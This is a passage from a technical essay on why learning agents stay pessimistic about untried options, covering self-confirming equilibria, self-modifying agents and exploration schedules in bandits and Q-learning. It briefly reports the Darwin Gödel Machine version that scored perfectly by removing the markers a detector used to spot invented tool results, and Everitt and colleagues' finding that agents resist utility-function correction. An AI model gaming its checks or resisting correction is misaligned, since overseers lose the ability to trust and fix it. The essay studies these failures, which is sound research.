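In the running example, "the new rule pays 0" is a decoy when the truth is 0.8, because an agent that believes it will choose the old rule and correctly predict that rule's reward. If the agent instead knew that the two rules' rewards add up to 1.3, it could observe 0.5 from the old rule and infer that the new rule pays 0.8 without testing it. Nearly any sensible algorithm solves problems this easy. In several standard families of bandits, including those where rewards are a linear function of an arm's features, Slivkins and colleagues found that the greedy algorithm fails in almost all cases. It does better when each decision comes with a context, such as facts about the current user, and the contexts are varied. With linear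 rewards, the variety of users then reduces the need for deliberate exploration.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In all the cases so far, the agent ends up with correct beliefs about the results of what it does and a wrong belief about something it doesn't do. Game theorists call it a self-confirming equilibrium when everyone's actions are the best ones given such beliefs, and the idea also applies to a single agent. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a central bank that can let its currency float or peg it to the dollar. A boom is worth 1 to the bank under a floating currency and 1.5 under a peg, and a speculative attack costs 1. The bank knows nobody will attack a floating currency. It believes the chance of an attack on a peg is either 10%, which is correct, or 90%.

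A boom has a true probability of 50% under a float and 83.3% under a peg, so floating is worth 0.5 on average and pegging 1.15. But if the chance of an attack on a peg were 90%, floating would be better under each of the bank's theories about booms. A bank that gives enough weight to that possibility floats its currency and sees no attacks, as it expected. Because floating teaches it nothing about how often speculators would attack a peg, it never changes its policy. How much weight this takes depends on the bank's patience, but for any discount factor below 1, some prior keeps the bank floating forever. This happens even though an attack would reduce the bank's payoff only in that period, and the bank could abandon the peg afterwards.

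### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent that gives the truth no prior weight can misjudge an option even after trying it many times. Suppose the old rule in the noisy example still pays a sure 0.5 and the new rule pays 1 with probability 0.7, but the agent thinks this probability must be either 0.4 or 0.95. A typical run of ten tries, with seven 1s and three 0s, is about four times as likely under 0.4 as under 0.95. As the agent keeps trying the new rule, it becomes more certain that the rule pays 0.4 on average, although it has been collecting 0.7, and it eventually returns to the old rule.

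Fudenberg and colleagues showed this more generally for agents who think that each option's results are independent of the others'. If the hypothesis that best fits an option's results makes it look worse than some alternative would be under any hypothesis the agent considers, the agent almost surely tries that option only a finite number of times. This can happen to the best option, even if the agent initially thought it might be the best. Patience makes such lock-in rare when the agent's hypotheses include the true one, but otherwise it can happen however patient the agent is.

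Their general theorem describes which actions such an agent can settle on. As long as the agent repeats one action, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best predict that action's results, as measured by relative entropy. The agent can settle on the action only if it is the best choice under those hypotheses, which economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. When several hypotheses fit equally well, the action must be optimal under each of them, at least for some belief about the actions not taken. Otherwise, random fluctuations in the data will eventually push the agent's belief towards a hypothesis under which another action is better, and the agent will switch.

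Some agents therefore never settle. One example is a seller whose customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, while the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy, which fits both theories equally badly. The seller wavers between them forever, changing the price each time, and never learns the true range.

Other agents trap themselves, as in an example about effort. An agent chooses effort 0, 1 or 2, and the true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. A success is worth as much as the effort put in, and each unit of effort reduces the payoff by 0.5, so the average payoffs are 0, 0 and 0.8. The agent underestimates how much effort matters. It believes the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, all shifted by its personal skill, which can add or subtract up to 1/4.

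If the agent makes no effort, it succeeds one time in twelve. This is exactly the rate its theory predicts for the lowest possible skill, since 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. At that skill level, it would expect to succeed at full effort only five times in twelve and to lose about 0.17 on average, so making no effort looks best. If it makes full effort, it succeeds nine times in ten, concludes that it is skilled and carries on. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent whose initial belief rules out no skill level in the range can end up in either state with positive probability. An agent that starts out fairly confident can have a run of failures, reduce its effort and then fail more often as a result.

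*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a similar process in a person who overestimates their own ability and is certain of that estimate. Output depends on the person's ability, on an outside factor such as the quality of their team-mates, and on how well the person's action suits that factor. Even if the person starts with a correct view of the team, output falls short of their expectations. Because they never doubt their ability, they blame the team. They then take more control, which makes the results worse and seems to confirm that the team is poor.

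In a simple version, output equals ability plus team quality, minus a loss of roughly k for each unit of distance between the person's action and the one that suits the team, with k below 1. Suppose the person overestimates their ability by 1. They first lower their estimate of the team by 1 and change their action to match. This reduces output by k, so they lower the estimate by a further k, then by k², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k). The final estimate is too low by 2 when k = 0.5 and by 10 when k = 0.9, so the person ends up further from the right action when choosing it matters more.

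Underconfidence is much less harmful. A person who underestimates their ability by 1 does better than expected, credits the team and changes their action. The change makes their results worse, which then lowers their estimate of the team. The error ends up at 1/(1 + k), or 0.67 for k = 0.5.

The overconfident person updates on every result, and their beliefs converge with probability 1. They eventually predict their average output correctly, so comparing forecasts with results would not reveal the mistake. Heidhues and colleagues also show that a person whose first action was close to the right one would end up with a more accurate belief if they could never change that action. More data of the same kind will not correct the overconfident person's mistake unless their hypotheses include the true combination of ability and team quality.

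### Pessimism about untried options in people

Jerker Denrell and James March argued in 2001 that any learner who repeats what has worked will be biased against risky and new options. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. The bias arises because a learner who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while one who underestimates it stays away and keeps the error. Likewise, in the noisy example above, one in 16 agents with a good new rule ends up convinced that it is bad, but no agent with a bad rule keeps it forever. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner then takes longer to abandon an option that begins badly.

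The hot stove effect requires a bad experience, but Guo and Yu, in *Why so gloomy?*, report pessimism about options that people had never tried. They had 107 students play 200 bandit games each. In each game, the students made 15 choices among four ice-fishing holes in a lake. The four lakes had average success rates of 0.67 or 0.33 and high or low variation between holes. Before fishing in a lake, the students learned whether fish were abundant there and how much the holes varied, and saw the catch from ten attempts at each of 20 random spots. At the end of each game, 32 of the students also estimated the success rate of every hole they had never used.

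The students' estimates were significantly below the true average in three of the four lakes, all but the one with few fish and little variation. Their estimates did not differ significantly between lakes, although the true average was twice as high in the rich lakes as in the poor ones. The students seem to have started with a low expectation and hardly adjusted it to what they were told.

Guo and Yu suggest that this pessimism may be useful. In the model that best predicted the students' choices, they expected success rates to change about once every three or four choices, though the rates were fixed throughout a game. They also chose partly at random, favouring the holes that looked better. In simulations, a learner with these habits earned more if it underestimated the average success rate. The most profitable estimate was even lower than the one that fitted the students.

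At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. People may have left a hole untried because they already thought it was poor, or may have rated it lower afterwards to justify their choice. Guo and Yu reply that this does not explain why the underestimation was larger in the rich lakes. But if people give similar estimates everywhere, those estimates will automatically fall further short where the true average is higher. The students also earned only slightly less than an optimal player with the correct prior would have, so it is unclear how much their low expectations reduced their earnings. The experiment is good evidence that people can be too pessimistic about what they haven't tried, but it doesn't show that this pessimism kept them from finding the better holes.

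## When the pessimism is about changing one's own learning

An angler who tries a new fishing hole judges the catch the same way as before and can walk back to the old hole. An agent that adopts a new learning rule may be unable to do either, because it now uses that rule to interpret the evidence, including any evidence that the change was a mistake.

### How a change of learning rule differs from other actions

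The reversible version of the running example takes for granted that the agent will recognise a reward of 0 as a failure and go back, but a bad learning rule may be bad at exactly that. Let q be the probability, at each step, that an agent under a bad new rule notices the problem and returns to the old rule. With discount factor g, switching to a bad rule then has value

0.5gq / (1 − g + gq).

This equals 0.5g when q = 1, as in the reversible version, and 0 when q = 0, as in the permanent one. At g = 0.99, lowering q from 1 to 0.01 reduces the threshold for w from 0.984 to 0.544. An agent with w = 0.9 needs a q of at least 0.14, so even while using a bad rule, it would have to detect the rule's failure within about seven steps on average.

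A change can therefore become irreversible because it alters how the agent interprets evidence. It can also become irreversible for simpler reasons, such as the agent overwriting the old rule or losing the ability to edit its own code. The change then lasts unless someone outside resets the agent.

A random trial may also mislead the agent. The benefits of a learning rule appear over many steps, so an agent that adopts one for a single random step may see only the disruption of switching. Other parties may respond differently to a random change than to a lasting one, as with the job applicant in the earlier example who would steal only as a rare experiment.

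### What perfect rationality guarantees

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) defined each action as both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will use at the next step. A policy here maps whole histories to actions, so it already includes ordinary learning. A Q-learning agent follows one policy throughout, even as its table of estimates changes, and modifies itself only if it replaces its program. An agent can also change its policy by accident, as a Mars rover does if it drives into a rock and damages its computer.

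In a variant of the model, the agent can replace its utility function, which rates how good each history is. What it does depends on how it evaluates plans. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time, so its best plan is to install one that gives every history the maximum score. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions regardless of any modification, so all modifications look equally good to it and it may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

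Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for the realistic agent. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof relies on the fact that a policy that would act worse after some possible percept has a lower expected value now, so the agent would not install it. The result covers only the histories the agent actually goes through, and it assumes the agent knows what each modification would do.

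"Just as good" is also judged by the agent's own beliefs, which a modification cannot change in this model. An agent with w = 0.9 that refuses the better rule forever therefore satisfies the theorem. A perfectly rational agent has nothing to gain from a new policy here, because its first policy is already the best response to every history, given its beliefs. The extra 0.3 per step in the example would have to come from actions in the world that the new rule chooses and the old one doesn't, and the agent could already take those actions if it believed they were better. Better learning rules are attractive mainly to agents with limited computing power. Everitt and colleagues mention faster computation as a possible benefit of self-modification, but their model leaves it out.

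The theorem also has an awkward consequence for exploration. Suppose a designer adds epsilon-greedy choice to the agent with w = 0.9 in the permanent version, so that it switches rules with probability 0.05 at each step. At g = 0.99, the agent's expected value V for this arrangement satisfies

V = 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99V),

which gives 0.147. Without the exploration, the agent expects 0.5. The true values are 0.752 with exploration and 0.5 without. An agent that can edit itself would therefore remove the exploration and believe it had more than tripled its prospects. Everitt and colleagues list this as an open problem: realistic agents may turn themselves into agents that do not explore.

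*Musings on Exploration*, an online essay on decision theory, makes the same prediction. One commenter objected that an agent would keep its exploration steps if it could recognise that they were useful. But a perfect Bayesian planner would take any step it recognised as useful without being forced. The requirement changes its behaviour only when it calculates that it shouldn't take the step, and in those cases it would also calculate that it should drop the requirement. The objection is stronger for an agent that can't compute its best plan. Another commenter pointed out that the Bayes-optimal policy is much harder to compute than posterior sampling, a simple method of exploring. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. An agent that knows it plans poorly could have good reason to keep such a method.

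Agents sometimes resist change because of their utility function rather than a false belief. If a designer gives a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later wants to correct it, the agent will resist, since the corrected version would pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns may likewise want to stop learning. Such an agent could correctly predict the results of the change and still refuse, so evidence about those results would not persuade it.

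### How small errors grow

The harmlessness result depends on flawless optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that optimise slightly imperfectly. Their ε-optimizer makes choices whose expected value is at most ε below the best possible. If the agent cannot modify itself, this limit holds at every later step because the same optimizer still makes the choices, whereas if it can, the limit need only hold when measured from the start.

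That difference is large because discounting makes future losses look small. A loss of δ that begins n steps from now reduces the present value by only γⁿδ, where γ is the discount factor, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today may install a policy that will lose ε/γⁿ after n steps. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this possible loss reaches 1, the maximum on the scale from 0 to 1, after 459 steps. Making the optimizer a hundred times more accurate delays this by only about another 459 steps. With γ = 0.9 and the original ε, the possible loss reaches 1 after 44 steps. Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent can come close to this worst case, though they do not claim that typical agents would.

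An agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge fares better, because its loss does not grow with time. Suppose its probabilities for the next percept are always within a total variation distance ε of the true ones. The loss, on the scale from 0 to 1, is then at most

2 − 2(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

At γ = 0.99, this is 0.18 for ε = 0.001 and 0.995 for ε = 0.01. For the pessimist in the running example, the distance is 0.9 for the first reward after a switch, and the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. The pessimist's loss does stay constant at 0.3 per step, but this also means that the agent never recovers.

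### Waiting for a proof or running a test

One way to rule out harmful changes is to require a proof before each one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program from the 2000s, runs its current code while searching for proofs about it. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial program, utility function and assumptions about the environment. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search.

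The proof requirement doesn't correct a pessimistic axiom. If the machine's axioms give the new learning rule a 0.9 probability of ruin, it can prove that switching is worth 0.08 and keeping the old rule is worth 0.5, so it keeps the old rule. If the axioms state only that the new rule's reward lies between 0 and 1, the machine can't prove that switching is better, so it again keeps the old rule. Observations can supply further premises, but the current program determines what the machine observes. The machine therefore depends on its axioms much as a Bayesian agent depends on its prior, and Leike's Gödel prior shows that a demand for proof can paralyse an agent completely.

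The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It starts from a coding agent, a program that directs a fixed language model to write software. The agent edits its own program, and the system runs the edited version on a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive. The system picks the next version to edit from the whole archive, favouring versions with high scores and those with few descendants but giving the others some chance. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, up from 20% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which contains tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

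Nobody has to expect a gain before a test of this kind. The edited version runs in a separate environment, the old one stays in the archive, and an outside program compares their scores. In the example's terms, this makes q equal to 1, because the agent that has changed isn't the one that evaluates the change. The system also gives changes time to lead to improvements, since a version with a mediocre score can still become the ancestor of a good one. However, pessimism can still limit which changes are tested, because the system tests only edits that the language model proposes.

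The separation between the judge and the judged can also fail. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from inventing the results of tools they had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to spot invented results. This change altered how later evidence was read, which made the change look like a success.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor from Schmidhuber's group later in 2025, addresses another weakness, which is that a version's own score turned out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. It therefore chooses which version to edit by the results of the descendants each has produced so far. This measure is more relevant to a change of learning rule, because such a change is meant to improve what the agent learns afterwards.

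### Switching models when a rival fits better

An agent can also change how it learns without editing its code, by replacing the model it uses to interpret its data. In the economic theory of *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an agent uses one model at a time and keeps a rival in reserve. Each model has its own parameters and its own prior over them. The agent chooses its actions using the current model, but it also tracks the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data so far under the rival divided by their probability under the current model. When this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent switches, and it may switch back later by the same test. Ba justifies using this rule instead of full Bayesian averaging by arguing that people can hardly assign probabilities to every conceivable model of the world.

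Such an agent can switch models given enough evidence, yet it can also keep a wrong model forever. In the running example, suppose the current model predicts a reward of 0 from the new rule, while the rival correctly predicts 0.8. The agent keeps the old rule, and both models predict its reward of 0.5 with certainty. The Bayes factor therefore stays at 1 and never reaches any threshold above 1.

Ba's general result describes which models can survive even against the true one. It requires two things:

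1. The model must support a stable self-confirming equilibrium, like that of the central bank that never tries a peg. "Stable" means that an agent using only this model has a positive probability of eventually taking only the equilibrium's actions.
2. The model's prior must give the parameter values behind such equilibria a total probability greater than 1 divided by the switching threshold. With a threshold of 20, that is more than 5%.

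A short calculation shows where the second condition comes from. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the model puts 10% of its prior on parameter values that predict the agent's results exactly. The model then assigns any data at least a tenth of their true probability, so the rival can reach a Bayes factor of 20 only if it assigns the data at least twice their true probability. The ratio of the rival's probability to the true one starts at 1 and averages at most 1 from then on, so the chance that it ever reaches 2 is at most one half. If the agent keeps to the equilibrium's actions, its model therefore survives with a probability of at least one half.

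If a model mispredicts the data that the agent keeps collecting, a slightly corrected version will fit better. The evidence for the correction then grows without limit, and even a very reluctant agent eventually switches. So an agent that places no restriction on the alternatives it considers can keep a wrong model indefinitely only if the model's remaining errors concern actions the agent doesn't take. But an agent that considers only certain kinds of alternatives, such as other linear models, may keep a model that predicts its data badly because every alternative it considers does worse.

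A simple wrong model can be more durable than the correct one because, with fewer parameters, its prior can put more weight on the values that matter. In one of Ba's applications, people who don't fully allow for media bias can switch from a correct but complex view of politics to a false one with only two possibilities, and then keep it. Lowering the threshold for switching models doesn't reliably help, because a run of misleading data can then more easily displace the correct model. Ba also finds that overconfidence about one's own ability can persist against any competing model, while underconfidence cannot in a wide range of cases.

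### When the exploration itself is penalised

In the examples so far, the pessimist would have discovered its mistake in one trial. In the decision problem Troll Bridge, a trial gives misleading evidence. A troll watches a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. *Musings on Exploration* discusses a version in which exploration is a bad reason. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 for staying and 1 for crossing, but 0 if it crosses on an exploration step.

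An epsilon-greedy agent that initially values the crossing at less than 0.5 crosses only when it explores. It receives 0 each time, so its estimate falls further. An otherwise identical agent that starts above 0.5 crosses by choice and receives 1. With an epsilon of 0.1, the pessimist averages 0.475 per step and the optimist 0.925, and neither has a reason to change. Recording deliberate and exploratory crossings separately would keep the pessimist from drawing a false conclusion, but it would still have no record of a deliberate crossing.

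Subtler methods of exploration also fail, because the troll can target whatever makes the agent explore. Some algorithms add a bonus for the information an action may bring, and the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. Others return to rarely used actions at a declining rate, and the troll can blow up the bridge on those returns. The essay initially made an exception for Thompson sampling, the posterior-sampling method described above, because it has no separate exploration step. A commenter replied that it still randomises over beliefs, and the author conceded that a troll could punish any crossing that was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

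The essay concludes that the problem is unfair. An agent learns what its actions cause by running something like a randomised trial, and this environment punishes it for doing so. That seems a fair judgement of the agent, since no learner can do well in every environment. The practical difficulty remains, though, because changing a learning rule can resemble crossing this bridge. If other people trust an agent that reviews its methods carefully and distrust one that changes them at random, random changes will look bad to the agent even when a considered change would help.

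*Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a harsher case for agents that reason about their own code in formal logic. Here a successful crossing pays 10, staying pays 0, and an exploded bridge pays −10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and that I cross anyway.
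2. I can also prove that staying pays 0, so I did not cross because it looked better. Either I was exploring or my logic is inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing does pay −10.
4. If there is a proof that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent can therefore prove that crossing is bad, so it doesn't cross.

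An ordinary reinforcement learner with a hopeful prior crosses in this environment, but the logical agent refuses whatever its prior was. According to the essay, one kind of logical learner may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop for good when it finds the proof. In a related version without random exploration, the agent refuses however small the penalty for an explosion is, even if it is only a millionth of a unit.

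Readers disagreed about whether this reasoning is faulty. One wrote that it seems sane, because an agent that crosses only with a proof that crossing is good must have proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. The essay's author accepted much of this for agents that act only on proofs, but not for agents that can weigh risks, which should be able to treat their own possible inconsistency as a small danger and cross anyway. Instead, they judge crossing bad because only a defective agent would cross, and judge that agent defective because crossing is bad. A learner that regards any wish to change its methods as a sign of malfunction would reason in a similar circle.

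A different obstacle arises when the world reacts to a plan before the agent can carry it out. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and can predict perfectly whether the traveller would pay for a lift on arrival in town. The driver offers the lift only if the traveller would pay. Suppose the situation repeats, and being left behind is very bad for the traveller but not fatal. A learning agent in the traveller's position that normally pays might decide to explore by refusing to pay the next time it is in town. The driver foresees the refusal and leaves the agent in the desert. The agent can't carry out its experiment there, so its plan to refuse stays in force for the next round. It can remain in the desert indefinitely, a condition known as stuck exploration.

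The simplest repair is to let a pseudo-random function of the round number decide when the agent explores. The agent is then left behind in those rounds and gets a lift in the others, so it still never sees what happens when it refuses to pay in town. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence could infer from this pattern that someone is predicting it. AIXI cannot directly infer this, because it models itself as separate from its environment.

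Another proposal is for the agent to commit at random to paying or refusing before each round, with probabilities that depend on earlier results and never reach 0 or 1. The agent then learns that committing to refuse leaves it in the desert, and it gradually shifts toward committing to pay. This works because the agent experiments with its commitment, which is what the driver responds to. It works when the agent has only a few commitments to compare. For a learning rule, that suggests testing what happens when the agent adopts the rule as a standing policy, including any reactions this provokes, and not just testing single steps under it.

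Other proposals don't require the agent to run the experiment in its own life. One commenter on *Musings on Exploration* observed that, in theories based on logical reasoning, an agent can learn mostly by simulating the exploration of similar but simpler agents. The essay favours letting a human choose when the agent suspects a trap. It also predicts that evidence from elsewhere will rule out most imaginary traps, as small tests in uninhabited places can show whether a large weapon is dangerous. A reply pointed out that a broad prior also contains simple hypotheses that predict well until some decisive moment and then mislead the agent, so no earlier evidence would expose them.

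### Agents that predict their own actions

All these problems depend on what an agent expects itself to do, and some agents learn this the same way they learn about the world. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such agent, Self-AIXI. While AIXI searches through all its possible future plans, Self-AIXI keeps two Bayesian mixtures, one over environments and one over policies that might be its own. At each step, it picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming its later actions will follow the policy mixture. It then updates this mixture on the action it just took. As it learns to predict its own improved choices, it can improve on them further.

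Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions become accurate in expectation if its mixture over policies gives positive weight to its true policy. This is the on-policy convergence result with the roles of policy and environment exchanged. Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's when both are calculated under the mixture over environments. In small experiments with practical approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI's did better in three environments and equally well in two.

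The second theorem needs an extra condition, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". They conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. His example is an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. A planner would decide to jump in and then swim, but an agent that predicts its later actions and isn't sure it will swim may never jump in, and so never find out whether it would.

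With the numbers from the running example, staying is worth 0.5, the other island 0.8 and drowning 0. If w is the agent's probability that it would sink, the agent jumps only if w is below 0.375, as with the permanent switch. The theorem's condition, as the proof uses it, compares how far the agent's predicted behaviour falls short of the best plan after different actions. It limits how much larger this shortfall may be after any possible action than after the actions the agent really takes. At a discount factor of 0.99, the margin is about 1%. With w = 0.9, the agent stays, and the predicted shortfall is 0.3 after staying and 0.72 after jumping, so the condition fails.

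This pessimism concerns only the agent itself, and AIXI would not suffer from it. But an agent is sometimes right to distrust its later actions. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, while a self-predicting agent could learn to stay out. Wyeth concludes that an agent faces a trade-off between trusting its plans and noticing that it does not carry them out. He tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but he has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may still underestimate actions it doesn't take.

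Where Catt and colleagues' theorem holds, Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI, judged by the agent's own beliefs, so the theorem doesn't remove pessimism about the world. If those beliefs assign a 0.9 probability of permanent ruin to a new learning rule, AIXI keeps the old rule, and Self-AIXI learns to predict correctly that it will keep the old rule too.

The embedded agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use a single mixture over "universes", each of which specifies both the agent's policy and its surroundings. The convergence of their beliefs, mentioned earlier, therefore extends to forecasts of their own actions. But this convergence covers only what the agent does, so it doesn't correct beliefs about changes the agent hasn't tried.

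An embedded agent differs in treating its own action as evidence about the universe it is in. Suppose an agent with w = 0.9 trusts its judgement, and believes it would switch rules with probability 0.2 if the new rule were good but only 0.01 if it were ruinous. When it considers switching, the odds of ruin fall from 9:1 to 0.45:1, which corresponds to w = 0.31, so it switches. If it instead believes that a switch would most likely be a malfunction, and reverses the two probabilities, the odds rise to 180:1. Neither calculation uses any observation of the new rule, and both depend on an untested belief the agent has about itself.

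Wyeth describes a case in which a self-predicting agent's estimates become right for every action, including those it would not choose. This requires an outside disturbance that occasionally changes the agent's choices and gives every action at least a fixed probability of being taken. He acknowledges that this assumption implicitly adds exploration.

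## Exploration requirements in bandits and finite-state problems

The disturbance in Wyeth's argument corrects the agent's estimates by accident. An exploration requirement has the same effect on purpose.

Suppose the pessimist of the running example, with w = 0.9, tries the new learning rule with probability 0.01 at each step. It then first switches after 100 steps on average, and has a 1% chance of still waiting after 459 steps. The first reward of 0.8 lowers w to 0. As with epsilon-greedy choice, the strength of the belief doesn't affect the length of the wait. The agent loses 0.3 units of reward per step while it waits, or about 30 units in total on average.

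Noisy rewards slow recovery only slightly. In the earlier example, where a good rule gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, an unlucky agent gave up at odds of 16 to 1 and would have continued at 4 to 1. To return to 4 to 1, it needs one more success than failures, which takes 1.67 trials on average, or 167 steps at an exploration rate of 1%. If bad luck makes it give up again, the required trials let it recover in the same way.

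### What Q-learning needs

In an MDP the agent can be wrong about an action in any of many states. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, b))

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. As Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, explain, convergence to the true optimal values demands little of the way the agent chooses its actions. It only has to try every action in every state infinitely often. (There are technical conditions too, chiefly that the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.)

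After many updates, the starting value's direct share of an entry is the product of all the factors 1 − α, and this product goes to 0 when the learning rates add up to infinity. The agent therefore loses any initial pessimism only in the entries it keeps updating, and a purely greedy learner may leave others alone forever. Greedy learning can still succeed. Singh and colleagues point out that it had produced the world's best backgammon program and strong systems for controlling elevators.

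An agent that acts at random forever also meets the condition, but it never uses what it has learned. Singh and colleagues therefore defined a class of policies that they called GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Such a policy has two properties:

1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes each action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it chooses the action with the highest estimate, with probability 1.

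They proved that under a GLIE policy both the estimates and the behaviour become optimal. The proof covers Q-learning and SARSA, a variant that replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent takes next. SARSA's estimates therefore include the reward lost to the agent's own exploration. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, an agent that never explores does best by moving towards a state that contains one penalised action (75.8 against 74.9). An agent that explores half the time does slightly better by staying away (58.8 against 58.6), because it would too often take that action at random.

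Fading exploration also makes the agent slower to detect changes in its environment. Exploring at a fixed rate avoids this, but the agent's behaviour then never becomes fully optimal. The results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they do not cover environments with traps.

### How quickly exploration may fade

To satisfy both GLIE conditions, the exploration rate must fall to 0, but not too fast. The Borel–Cantelli lemma determines how fast it can fall. Suppose the agent explores at step t with probability p(t), independently of its other steps. With probability 1, it explores only finitely many times if these probabilities have a finite sum, and infinitely often if their sum is infinite. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to about 1.645, so a rate of 1/t falls slowly enough but a rate of 1/t² falls too fast.

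One can check this by multiplying out the chance that the agent takes no exploration step between step m + 1 and step n:

- At a rate of 1/t, the chance is m/(m + 1) × (m + 1)/(m + 2) × … × (n − 1)/n = m/n, which goes to 0 as n grows.
- At a rate of 1/t², the same kind of cancellation leaves m(n + 1)/((m + 1)n), which approaches m/(m + 1).

With the second schedule, an agent that has reached step 100 has a chance of 100/101 of never exploring again.

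If the pessimist in the running example starts exploring at step 2, then at a rate of 1/t² it has a one-half chance of keeping the old rule forever. A rate of 1/t guarantees infinitely many trials, so the pessimist is certain to switch eventually. But the chance that it is still waiting after n steps is 1/n, which falls so slowly that the average wait for the first trial is infinite.

In an MDP the exploration steps are not independent, because the result of one affects which states the agent reaches and which actions it prefers later. Singh and colleagues therefore used an extended form of the lemma, which requires only that the probabilities, each calculated from the history so far, add up to infinity. Their schedule for epsilon-greedy choice is ε = c/n(s), where c lies between 0 and 1 and n(s) is the number of visits to the current state. The schedule must count visits instead of time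 steps. If the agent made its i-th visit to some state at step i², a rate of 1/t would give an exploration probability of 1/i² on that visit. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent would eventually stop exploring in that state.

An exploration schedule can also let the agent's beliefs determine whether it keeps trying an action. Boltzmann exploration picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), so it chooses actions with low estimates less often, especially as β grows. Singh and colleagues set β to ln n(s) divided by the largest gap between the best estimate and any other. Even the lowest-rated of m actions then has a probability of at least 1/(m × n(s)), which is enough to keep the trials going. If β instead grew as 2 ln n(s), without the division, an action rated 0.8 below the agent's favourite would have a probability of at most n(s)^(−1.6). These probabilities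 have a finite sum, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would again eventually stop trying the action.

### Optimism as a built-in requirement

Random exploration ignores what the agent already knows, so many trials test actions whose values it has already estimated well. The alternative is to add a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions the agent has less data on, and then choose greedily. In bandits, the standard method is the upper confidence bound (UCB). The agent picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus such as √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times it has tried that arm. Trying an arm shrinks its bonus while the bonuses of the other arms slowly grow, so the agent never permanently abandons an arm. Over T steps, it tries each inferior arm a number of times roughly proportional to log T.

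R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, applies the idea to MDPs. Until the agent has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it assumes that the action leads to the maximum reward forever. In the running example, the new rule would start with a value of 1. The agent would switch on its first step, receive 0.8 and stay, regardless of the weight w. If the new rule really paid 0 and the agent could go back, it would learn that just as fast and lose 0.5 in reward.

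The asymmetry behind the hot stove effect helps an optimistic agent, because an agent that starts by overrating every action will discover its errors.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for finite MDPs with noisy rewards and transitions. Their algorithm, UCRL2, repeats the following steps:

1. From the data so far, estimate the average reward and the transition probabilities for each action in each state, with a margin of error around each estimate.
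2. Consider all MDPs within these margins. With high probability, the true one is among them.
3. Find the MDP in this set that allows the highest average reward, and a nearly optimal policy for it.
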